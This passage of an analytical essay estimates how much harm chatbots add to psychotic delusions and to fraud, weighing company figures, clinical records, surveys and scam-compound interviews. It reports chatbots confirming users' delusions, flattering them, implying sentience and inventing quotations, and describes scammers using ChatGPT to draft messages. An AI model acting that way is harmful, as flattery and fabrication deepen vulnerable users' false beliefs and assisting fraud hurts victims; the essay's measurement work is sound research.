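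False alarms are another difficulty, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 0.02% of users are in such an emergency, and that the software finds all of them but also wrongly flags only one in every 2,000 of the others. It would then flag 0.07% of users, and five out of seven of them would not be in an emergency.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. The model rated 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, as having a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. Anthropic's category also covered more than delusions, because a conversation qualified if Claude either confirmed a delusional belief, such as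 one about a government plot, or gave the user fabricated information, such as an invented quotation.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for users whose words or actions showed they had taken on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. Sharma and colleagues consider 0.048% a likely lower bound, because users can act on a false belief without telling Claude. But the figure could also overstate the number of delusions, because many false beliefs, such as those about a boyfriend's hidden feelings, are just mistakes.

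Estimating how many people were affected from the number of conversations is harder still. At a rate of 0.076%, the sample would have contained about 1,140 severe conversations. They could have come from 1,140 people, or from a couple of hundred who each had five or six. The rate also depends on how other people use Claude. About 40% of Claude conversations are about software, where distortion is rare. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the rate would fall sharply even if no user became less deluded.

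Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the people missing from these totals. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study can't provide a rate. The 19 users used chatbots intensively, with 4,761 conversations in total, or about 250 each. In 37.5% of replies, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it implied that it was sentient.

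Yet only 15.5% of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking. People ask ordinary questions even in the middle of a delusion. Counting messages therefore makes such a person look mostly well, which is one reason OpenAI's figure for messages is so much lower than its figure for users.

GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats whose model Moore and colleagues could identify. As with the Vanderbilt dates, this proves little, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year and would dominate almost any collection of chats from then. GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusional content in the logs. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behave in ways characteristic of such spirals. New cases are therefore unlikely to have stopped with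 GPT-4o.

The logs also allow a rare check on automated counting. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages, then read every message it had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. The model was right about 69 of the 81 messages it marked as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 it marked as violent, a false alarm rate of 38% for violence, even though the researchers had chosen these people because they were unwell. In ordinary conversations, where real examples are much rarer, the same software would produce a higher share of false alarms. OpenAI and Anthropic use different software to look for different signs, so nobody can use these error rates to correct their figures, but errors of that size would change both companies' figures considerably.

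The main counts compare as follows.

| Source | What was counted | Among whom | Result | Likely error as a count of AI-linked delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt records | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | Mental health patients, over 3.4 years | 1 in 7,700 | Too low |
| Danish records | Delusions that chatbot use seemed to worsen | Psychiatric patients, over 2.8 years | 1 in 4,900 | Too low |
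| Blog survey, loose | Any reported AI psychosis | Respondents' friends, family and co-workers, per year | 1 in 10,000 | Could be either |
| Blog survey, strict | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | The same people, per year | 1 in 100,000 | Too low |
| Survey of young adults | Agreement with a statement about delusion-like experiences | Chatbot users at elevated risk of psychosis | 13–31% | Much too high |
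| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users, per week | 1 in 1,400 | Probably too high |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort reality | Claude conversations | 1 in 1,300 | Unknown, since it doesn't count people |

### How many users would be ill anyway

Masley's point that many users would have delusions even if chatbots affected nobody also applies to OpenAI's 560,000. About 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, by the World Health Organization's estimate. If they use ChatGPT as often as everyone else, the calculation is simple:

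800 million users × 0.3% = 2.4 million users with schizophrenia

Masley's figure of one delusion-prone person in 444 gives 1.8 million. Either way, OpenAI flagged far fewer people than the number expected to have been ill already. OpenAI notes that mental distress exists in every society, so some will appear in the conversations of any large group of users.

Buck and Maheux's survey partly supports the assumption that people prone to psychosis use chatbots at the normal rate. Young adults at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have ever used one, but those who did were more than twice as likely to use it several times a day (22%, compared with 10%). This more frequent use gives a company more chances to flag them and a chatbot more chances to affect them.

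However, the comparison with 2.4 million can't show that ChatGPT is harmless. Most people with schizophrenia are not in the middle of an emergency in any given week, and some of those who are won't mention it to ChatGPT. The number to compare with 560,000 is therefore smaller than 2.4 million:

expected number = users × prevalence × share who would show signs that week anyway

If 23% of users with schizophrenia would show signs in a typical week, they would account for all 560,000. If only 10% would, they would account for 240,000, and the other 320,000 would need another explanation. False alarms and mania in people with bipolar disorder would explain some of those, but chatbots might be responsible for the rest. Nobody has measured what share of users with schizophrenia would show signs, so sceptics and alarmed readers can each choose a share that makes OpenAI's figure fit their view.

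Existing illness also can't explain the most disturbing stories, which are about people with no psychiatric history. For those, the right base rate is the number of people who become psychotic for the first time. Studies usually find about 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Among 800 million users, that would be 200,000 a year, or nearly 4,000 a week, even if chatbots caused none of them. If Sheffield is right that people in the early stages of psychosis look to chatbots for answers, many of those 4,000 will have been talking to one intensively in the days before they broke down. Their families would find long, strange conversations and could reasonably blame the chatbot.

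The same base rate also weakens an argument sceptics often make, that hospitals would have noticed if chatbots were making people psychotic. If Alexander's strict rate is correct and chatbots caused every case, they would add one new case per 100,000 people to the usual 25, an increase of 4%. A hospital that normally sees 100 first episodes a year would see 104, but its numbers vary by about ten a year through chance alone. A 4% rise would stand out from chance only in a population with at least 2,500 first episodes a year, or about ten million people.

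## Testing whether the harm is new or moved over

The displacement share, d, is the fraction of AI-linked delusions that would have happened without chatbots. Researchers can't estimate it from case counts alone. They also need a stand-in for the world without chatbots, such as the years before chatbots spread, a week when one was unavailable, or similar people who never used one.

With a good stand-in, d is easy to calculate. Suppose chatbot users become psychotic at 1.5 times the rate of people who are like them in every other way. If chatbots never prevent an episode, two thirds of the users' cases would have happened anyway (1 ÷ 1.5), so d is about 0.67. Finding people who are that similar is much harder.

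### How large a rise would show

If chatbots made many people psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well, doctors would see more first episodes than the usual 25 or so per 100,000 people a year. A standard formula gives the amount of data needed to detect an increase:

T = 7.85 × (r₀ + r₁) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the old yearly rate, r₁ is the new one, and T is the number of person-years (one person followed for one year) needed before the change and again after it. The factor 7.85 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an extra 10 cases per 100,000, T is 7.85 × 0.0006 ÷ 0.0001², or about 470,000 person-years.

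| Extra first episodes per 100,000 people a year | The same rate across the United States | Person-years needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34,000 a year | 0.5 million |
| 5 | 17,000 a year | 1.7 million |
| 2 | 6,800 a year | 10 million |
| 1 | 3,400 a year | 40 million |

Detecting an effect a tenth the size takes about 85 times as much data. Ten million people would be enough to detect one extra case per 100,000 if researchers knew the old rate exactly and accepted a 50% chance of missing the rise. In practice, they also have to estimate the old rate, so they need more data. Researchers using records from Denmark, which has about six million people, could detect the largest of these effects within weeks, but for the smallest they would need nearly seven years of records from before the rise and as many from after it.

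The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, but diagnosis rates change for other reasons too. 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts* summarises a study of more than 12 million people in Ontario, using records from 1992 to 2023. New diagnoses of psychotic disorders rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 and fell among those aged 21 to 50. Spread over the whole period, a 60% rise is about 1.5% a year. At that pace, the rate in this younger age group would rise by 4% in under three years even without chatbots, which is as much as one extra case per 100,000 would add.

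The decline in Ontario's rates among older adults could hide a small chatbot effect. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that half of the 28 patients in the Vanderbilt records were over 27. Many of them therefore belonged to an age group in which Ontario's rates were falling. The patients' most common diagnosis was unspecified psychosis, which doctors often use when they can't yet tell what illness a patient has. In Ontario, new diagnoses of unspecified psychosis rose from 30 to 55 per 100,000 people around the time Canada loosened its cannabis laws, while schizophrenia stayed level. So the diagnosis that chatbot cases are most likely to receive can also nearly double for other reasons.

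The Ontario records stop in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out and five months before GPT-4o. They predate most of the reported cases, so they are useful as a baseline but can't show whether those cases added to the total. Comparisons between generations in the same study also need care. University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* notes that the cumulative figures leave out people born in the 1960s and early 1970s who fell ill young and then had no further contact with the health system. That makes the older generations look healthier than they were.

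### What a flat trend would rule out

A flat trend can still set a minimum for d. Suppose AI-linked first episodes occur at 10 per 100,000 people a year, and good records rule out a rise of more than 2 per 100,000 in all first episodes. At least 8 of those 10 would then have happened anyway, so d is at least 0.8. But if AI-linked first episodes occur at only 1 per 100,000, the same records would look flat whether d was 0 or 1.

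Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, draw a stronger conclusion from the lack of a visible surge. They argue that so many people now use chatbots that, if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, "we might expect to see significantly higher rates of clinical incidents". They think it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems and that vulnerable people seek out more intense conversations. They cite no incidence figures, but clinicians' impressions are consistent with their view. John Torous told Harvard Gazette that he is comfortable calling AI a very rare trigger of psychosis.

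The argument does rule out an epidemic. If one chatbot user in 1,000 became newly psychotic each year, and half the population used chatbots, first episodes would triple, and psychiatrists would certainly notice. They would probably notice a 40% rise too, or 10 extra cases per 100,000, at least in a large health service with good records. But at Astral Codex Ten's strict estimate of one case per 100,000 a year, no single clinic would see enough extra patients to notice, even though 3,400 more people would become psychotic every year across the United States.

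Timing weakens the argument further. People often go months without treatment after a first episode begins, and health statistics appear even later. If chatbots only make episodes start earlier, a ten-year average could look flat even though thousands of people lost months of health.

These figures wouldn't capture the worsening of an existing illness, because a register of first episodes counts each patient once. A man with schizophrenia who stops his medication on a chatbot's advice and spends six weeks in hospital wouldn't be counted again. Nielsen and Osler accept that such harm is possible. Their argument therefore concerns how many people chatbots newly make ill and has little bearing on the severity ratio.

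Total harm can stay flat even when something is suspected of adding to it, as with cannabis and schizophrenia in Canada. The share of schizophrenia cases that researchers link to cannabis use disorder rose steadily, and after legalisation it reached 18.9% among men aged 19 to 24, but the overall rate of schizophrenia barely changed. Cannabis may have replaced other triggers in people who would have fallen ill anyway, or other causes may have declined at the same time. We can't tell which from the trend alone, and the same would be true of chatbots.

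Nielsen and Osler also observe that many of the people in press reports seem to have had acute and transient psychosis, in which delusions appear suddenly, last for days or weeks, and clear up well. Tracking this condition alone could make an increase easier to detect. If it normally affected 5 people per 100,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, one extra case per 100,000 would be a 20% rise, and researchers could detect it with about 9 million person-years instead of 40 million. However, many such patients may recover without seeing a psychiatrist, and a doctor who has read about "AI psychosis" may diagnose the condition more readily.

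### When a chatbot changes or disappears

A natural experiment avoids some of these problems by using a sudden change. Cannabis laws and diagnostic habits don't shift much in a single week, so if harm jumps in the week a chatbot changes, the chatbot is the most likely cause.

The change that seems best suited to studying delusions came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users found the model unusable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If flattery causes delusions, they should have been more common during those days than in the weeks before and after.

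Hospital records are a poor place to look for psychotic episodes caused by the update. If 100 million Americans were using ChatGPT during the four days the update lasted, about 270 of them would have had a first psychotic episode in that time anyway. If the update raised the risk by half, it would have caused about 135 more, but those people would have reached doctors at different times over the following months. In a three-month window, they would be mixed in with about 6,250 ordinary first episodes, a number that varies by about 80 through chance alone, so even a 50% increase in risk would be hard to see. Four days may also be too short, since some delusions take weeks of conversation to build.

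OpenAI's own data would be much better evidence than anything outsiders can collect. The company's software flags possible signs of psychosis or mania in hundreds of thousands of users a week, so even a small percentage change would be noticeable. Companies also tend to release updates to some users before others, so those still waiting can serve as a comparison group over the same days. A rise in flagged conversations would not prove that more people had fallen ill, because a more encouraging chatbot might get people to say more about delusions they already had.

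Researchers outside the companies have mostly studied what people write online. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. The list includes the April update, OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and Character.AI's limits on users under 18. For 19 of the 30, they analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for shifts in mood unrelated to the changes.

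After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11%, although the range of uncertainty for suicidal thoughts includes no change. Suicidal language rose much more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play, than when they kept it. Do and colleagues report these effects across events, so we can't tell from them what the April update did by itself.

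These results are about losing a chatbot, which is different from never having had one. A smoker who quits feels worse for a fortnight, but that doesn't show that smoking was good for him. With only 14 days of data after each change, Do and colleagues could measure the distress of separation but not whether people were better or worse off six months later. The mix of people posting may also have changed. Distressed users have more reason than contented ones to visit a forum on the day their companion disappears, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody's health gets worse. Apart from shutdowns and other complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included changes only if users had complained about them, which favours the upsetting ones.

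In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) sorted 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum by topic. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and feeling attached to it began to increase almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. When GPT-5 replaced it, at least 30% of the complaints in the first week involved emotional uses. OpenAI's researchers had classed only about 2% of ChatGPT messages as related to companionship or social and emotional issues.

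Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and they point out that OpenAI introduced a memory feature and a new voice mode within a few months of GPT-4o. Posts also reflect what people think is worth posting. For example, questions about basic use became rarer over the three years even as use grew. The study suggests that something about ChatGPT in mid-2024 encouraged attachment, but it doesn't show whether the people who became attached would otherwise have become attached to a streamer, a forum or a friend.

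Later changes to ChatGPT came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers soon after removing it, began sending some emotional conversations to other models, and then announced that it would relax restrictions it had imposed because of mental health concerns. Someone who became deluded in October 2025 might have used several versions under different rules.

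Age limits offer a cleaner comparison in principle. On 25 November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it and are otherwise much the same. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that young people can easily sign up with a false age. If 70% of the 17-year-olds kept using the service this way, the measured effect would be less than a third of its true size, and researchers could correct for this only if they knew what share had stayed.

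Others may have moved to a different companion app. If so, a study that found no change in their mental health would be weak evidence of how they would have fared with only human influences.

A national ban comes closest to that world, although only for one company's product. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used the ban to study programmers' work on the code-sharing site GitHub. The ban had no consistent effect on their total activity, but programmers who belonged to an organisation became less likely to release finished software. Researchers can therefore use a ban to measure an effect if the outcome is common and has an exact date, but psychosis is uncommon and its onset has no exact date. Italy's 59 million people add up to only about 5 million person-years in a month, an eighth of what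 researchers would need to detect one extra case per 100,000. Few Italians had formed long relationships with ChatGPT by then, and anyone determined to reach it could use a VPN to disguise their location.

Outages are shorter still, usually lasting hours, but they come without warning, so users can't prepare. Researchers could use them to study what people do in the next hour, for example whether a lonely user calls a friend, opens another chatbot or goes to bed. Data from many outages could give a decent estimate of displacement for companionship, but a few hours without a chatbot would reveal almost nothing about delusions.

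### How other fields have measured displacement

Criminologists have long debated displacement, the possibility that burglars move to the next neighbourhood when police concentrate on one. To measure it, researchers track the change in burglaries in the target area and in the streets around it, both relative to a similar area farther away. Dividing the second change by the first gives a displacement quotient. If the target area has 100 fewer burglaries than expected and the surrounding streets have 30 more, 30% of those burglaries have moved.

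In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the comparisons. In 27%, crime also fell in places the measures hadn't covered. Complete displacement was unusual, although many people had expected it.

Researchers could do the same calculation for an age limit on companion apps. If chatbot-linked crises among teenagers fell by 50 and other crises rose by 20, about 40% of the harm would have moved. The count of other crises has to include teenagers who fall ill without any outside encouragement, because those cases would have happened anyway. A researcher who looked only for cults and online forums would miss them.

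The most striking result comes from suicides in Britain. In the early 1960s, household gas made from coal contained deadly amounts of carbon monoxide and accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then gradually switched to much less poisonous gas for reasons unrelated to suicide. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that between 1963 and 1975, yearly suicides by gas fell from 2,368 to 23, and all suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693. Gas suicides therefore fell by 2,345, while suicides by other methods rose by 324. Even if all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, only about 14% of the gas deaths moved to another method.

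That is an estimate of d, and it is far lower than many people expected, because they assumed that anyone determined to die would find another way. Sceptics about AI make a similar assumption when they say that people who spiral into delusion with a chatbot would have done so with Google. They could still be right, because a suicidal crisis often passes within hours or days, so an obstacle can save a life, whereas schizophrenia develops over months or years and doesn't depend on access to one particular thing. The gas figures are most relevant to people like Ms. A, who might have slept, recovered and never become deluded if no chatbot had answered her that night.

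Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied a similar question about YouTube in a 2024 paper, using bots that first copied the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others with the same history followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the difference was largest among bots that had copied the most partisan viewers. The users' own preferences seemed to matter more than the algorithm.

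Researchers could adapt this to delusions by sending the opening messages from real cases to a chatbot, a search engine and an online forum, and comparing the replies. That would show whether a chatbot offers more encouragement than the alternatives, but not how many people the extra encouragement makes ill, because the test involves no person whose beliefs could change. Researchers would also have to invent every message after the first reply, since a real user would respond differently to each source. YouTube researchers don't face this problem to the same degree.

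A simpler method is to ask people what they would have done otherwise. In 2018 Portland, Oregon, asked electric scooter renters how they would have made their last trip without a scooter. Among residents, 34% said they would have driven or taken a taxi or similar ride, and 37% said they would have walked. The scooters therefore replaced walking as well as driving, which mattered for claims about how much pollution they prevented.

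People know how they usually get to work, so their answers about scooters are fairly reliable. A person recovering from psychosis can't know whether she would have become psychotic without a chatbot, but she could say where else she had been looking for answers, and her search history might confirm it. When a conversation turns to spirits, secret messages or a dead relative, companies could also ask ordinary users where they would take it if the chatbot weren't available. Some would presumably say a friend, others a forum, others nowhere. The share who say nowhere would be a clue to how much of this conversation is new, even if few of those users ever become ill.

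### Which came first

All these methods are meant to show what happens when a chatbot is added or taken away. Most research instead compares people who use chatbots heavily with people who don't, but heavy use may be an early symptom of the harm rather than its cause.

Buck and Maheux's survey of young adults is consistent with this possibility but doesn't prove it. They recruited 1,003 people and kept 952 after excluding those who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions. Participants at elevated risk of psychosis were barely more likely than the rest to have tried generative AI (90% versus 88%), but they used it differently.

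| Among those who had used generative AI | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 18% | 9% |
| See AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
| See AI as a friend | 51% | 29% |
| See AI as a romantic partner | 7% | 3% |
| Typical session longer than 30 minutes | 13% | 10% |

The difference in session length is small enough to be due to chance, which is a little surprising because the best-known cases involve very long conversations. In this survey, people at higher risk came back more often but didn't report staying much longer. However, the half-hour threshold is low and wouldn't distinguish a 40-minute chat from one that lasted all night.

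People who had tried a chatbot did not score worse on proneness to psychosis than those who hadn't, which is some evidence that trying one doesn't make people more prone to it. But only 106 people in the sample had never used generative AI, too few to rule out a modest difference, and someone who has avoided chatbots until the age of 20 may be unusual in other ways. The finding also counts against a simple version of the sceptical view, that people prone to psychosis are much more likely to start using chatbots.

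The differences in frequency and purpose have several possible explanations. Odd and frightening experiences could lead a young man to a chatbot, the chatbot could strengthen them, or loneliness could cause both. Buck and Maheux surveyed each person only once, and say they can't tell which is happening. Higher scores for psychosis risk were most closely associated with using AI for emotional support, but they were also associated with using it for ordinary tasks and learning. Drafting emails with AI seems unlikely to make people paranoid, so part of the pattern probably reflects who chooses to use AI a lot.

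Studies of companionship also point to selection. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users with fewer friends and relatives around them were more likely to use it mainly for company. Since such people tend to have lower well-being anyway, companion users would look worse off than other users even if the app had no effect on them. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) think causation may well run both ways, with unrecognised symptoms driving heavy use that then makes the symptoms worse.

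Following people over time helps test whether the harm is new. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first took part in a Replika forum. They compared how these users' posts changed with how posts changed among similar people who wrote about other chatbots, voice assistants, or no AI at all. Relative to the comparison groups, Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after joining. They also wrote more about grief and about other people, which Yuan and colleagues don't regard as simply harmful.

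Comparing each person with their own past removes stable differences, such as a lifelong tendency to loneliness, but not the effects of a divorce that happened in the same month. People often turn to a companion app because something has just gone wrong, and their posts would have become sadder even without the app. The start date is also approximate, because somebody might use Replika happily for a year and visit the forum only when it starts to upset them.

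*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed companion users twice to find out whether chatbots hurt people by replacing human company. More intense use was associated with lower well-being at the second survey. The link through reduced time with other people was −0.02, compared with −0.11 for everything else, so displaced human contact accounted for only about 15% of the total. Even that share is uncertain, because well-being and time with people were both measured at the second survey, and feeling low could have led people to see others less. The analysis also covered only people still using a chatbot, and those who had quit, whether from boredom or because they were badly hurt, could have had quite different results.

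### A cohort that could settle the direction

To find out which comes first, researchers would have to start with people who are not yet psychotic and follow them closely. First episodes of psychosis are too rare in the general population for this, since a group of 1,300 ordinary adults would have about one every three years. But clinics already identify young people at high risk, and roughly 15% of them become psychotic within a year.

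Buck and Maheux found that 22% of their elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day. If the same share of such patients do, and if heavy use raises the yearly risk from 15% to 22.5%, a cohort of about 1,300 would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a large study for this field, and several countries might have to run it together, but it is far smaller than one of 40 million person-years.

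The researchers would interview everyone each month about symptoms, sleep, drug use and social contact. With permission, they would measure chatbot use from logs, because people remember it badly. OpenAI has already combined surveys with usage data. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a survey of more than 4,000 users and three months of records from about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. The clinicians judging whether someone had become psychotic shouldn't know how much that person used a chatbot.

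The most important comparison would be between the same person's symptoms and chatbot use over time. If a patient's suspicions grow in March and her chatbot use rises in April, the illness is probably driving the use. If her use rises in March while her symptoms are steady, and her suspicions grow in April, the chatbot is a more plausible cause. Both patterns could appear in the same patient. The monthly interviews should also cover forums, psychics and religious groups, to show whether people who talk less to chatbots get the same encouragement elsewhere.

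If the risk really were 22.5% with heavy use and 15% without it, d would be about 0.67 among these high-risk patients. It could be much lower in people with no known vulnerability, since few of them would have become psychotic anyway. A study of high-risk patients can't measure d in that group, which includes the most alarming cases reported in the press.

Even with careful timing, a bad month of insomnia could increase chatbot use first and bring on symptoms a few weeks later, making the chatbot appear to be the cause. Randomising would address this. Researchers couldn't ethically give vulnerable patients a more flattering chatbot, but they could offer a random half of the cohort help with cutting down, or a version designed to question delusional ideas. If that half had fewer episodes, insomnia couldn't explain the difference, because chance would have spread the bad sleepers across both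 halves. The patients most attached to their chatbots might refuse, as they probably did in the trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop, so researchers should keep following those who refuse and compare everyone by what they were offered, whether or not they accepted it.

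## What AI adds to fraud

Fraud is easier to measure than delusion because victims lose a definite sum of money and the authorities were recording those losses long before chatbots existed. Fraud was already an industry before chatbots, with offices, staff and sales targets, so the harm AI adds is the extra money the industry takes because of AI.

### Losses that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints from the public in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for about 85% of the losses. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI.

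The labelled losses are 4.3% of the total. AI added between zero and $893 million in these cases, depending on how much of that money criminals would have stolen without it. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024, so even the full $893 million would explain only about a fifth of the rise. It would explain less if some AI-related losses had already occurred in 2024, but there is no earlier figure to subtract. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* notes that this was the center's first annual report with a section on AI.

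Reported losses were also growing faster before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 than after. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, compared with 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At the earlier rate, losses would have reached about $40 billion in 2025, nearly twice the actual figure. AI may still have added to losses, because the early surge coincided with the pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom, and fraud might have levelled off without AI.

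The FBI's figures by type of crime suggest that the severity ratio is not close to 2, even though the average loss was about $40,000 for AI-labelled complaints and $21,000 for all complaints.

| Type of crime | AI-labelled losses | Share of all losses of this type | Average AI-labelled loss | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
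| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Tech and customer support scams | $19 million | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| All crimes | $893 million | 4.3% | $40,000 | $21,000 |

Investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI, makes up 19% of AI-labelled complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the ratio of AI-labelled losses to average losses falls to about 1.2. AI-labelled losses are smaller than average in romance and tech support scams. They are much larger than average in business email compromise, where criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. However, only 135 of those complaints mention AI, so a few huge thefts could explain the difference.

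The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions AI, so it can miss fraud that used AI and include fraud that didn't. A woman who sends money after hearing her grandson's cloned voice may never learn that a computer produced it. A man who puts his savings into a bogus fund that advertises "AI trading" will probably mention AI, even if the swindlers used none. Even when the label is correct, the loss might have happened without AI, since a gang might have used a chatbot only to fix the grammar of a message it would have sent anyway.

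SecureWorld, in *FBI* (2026), called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI similarly compares the $632 million in AI-labelled investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the same gap would appear if most investment scammers had not used AI at all. The $893 million is probably too low as a count of losses in which AI played some part, but it could easily overstate the harm AI added.

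### Victims who tell nobody

Many victims never complain to anyone. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) says the official figures probably capture only a fraction of the true losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which covers consumer scams more broadly, recorded $15.9 billion in losses in 2025, up from $12.5 billion. That total overlaps with the FBI's, so adding the two would count some losses twice.

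Surveys of the general public can find victims who did not report the fraud. In a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, about 1.25% of adults, or 3 million people, said they had lost money to personal financial fraud in the past year. Only 14% of them had told the police. An FTC survey in the same year counted about 40 million victims, because it covered many more kinds of fraud, including worthless weight-loss products. As with cults, the estimate depends mainly on the definition used.

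Dividing the FBI's $20.9 billion by 14%, the share of victims who report, gives about $149 billion, which is probably too high. Victims in the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey had lost about $1,100 on average, compared with nearly $21,000 in the FBI's complaints. People who lose their life savings are presumably more likely to report it than people who lose the price of a fake concert ticket, so including unreported fraud would raise the number of cases by a much larger proportion than the money lost.

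Counting unreported fraud would change AI's 4.3% share only if victims of AI-assisted fraud report at a different rate from other victims. If victims of AI-assisted fraud report half as often, the share rises to about 8%.

A survey that repeats the same questions every year is more useful, because its trend doesn't depend on people's willingness to complain. The Crime Survey for England and Wales found about 3.7 million frauds in the year to March 2020, 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 and 4.2 million a year later. Fraud was below its pre-pandemic level more than a year after ChatGPT came out, then rose by almost a third. AI might have contributed to the rise, but fraud also fluctuated before AI was widely used, and a single rise can't show the cause.

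### Inside the scam compounds

Some of the best evidence on how criminals use AI comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance-baiting. In this fraud, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks and then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Organised gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with workers they have trafficked and threatened with violence. The FBI puts American losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 at $7.2 billion.

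Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. The insiders included 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in higher positions, such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They said that junior workers find targets and win their trust, then hand them over to senior staff, who take the money.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the junior work. Gressel and colleagues say this work could readily be automated because it consists of scripted text conversations. However, the figure comes from a single division and counts people doing work that AI might take over, so it is weak evidence of how many people AI has replaced.

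All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers in their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. A minority described trials of further automation. None described AI running a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. They also wanted people to handle the final stage, where a mistake could waste weeks of work.

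These interviews suggest that the FBI's label misses much of the AI use in fraud, but they also show why AI use is a poor measure of added harm. Suppose that AI played some part in all $7.2 billion of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and that it raised the gangs' takings by 10%. Without AI they would have taken about $6.5 billion (7.2 ÷ 1.1), so AI would have added roughly $650 million. That is less than the FBI's AI-labelled total, even though AI would have been involved in eight times as much money. If AI raised takings by 50%, it would have added $2.4 billion. We can't tell from the interviews which percentage is closer, because the insiders described how they worked and couldn't know what they would have earned without ChatGPT.

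### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could win people's trust as well as a human operator could. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people for a study of online relationships. One was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each volunteer texted both partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Of the 32 who started, 22 finished.

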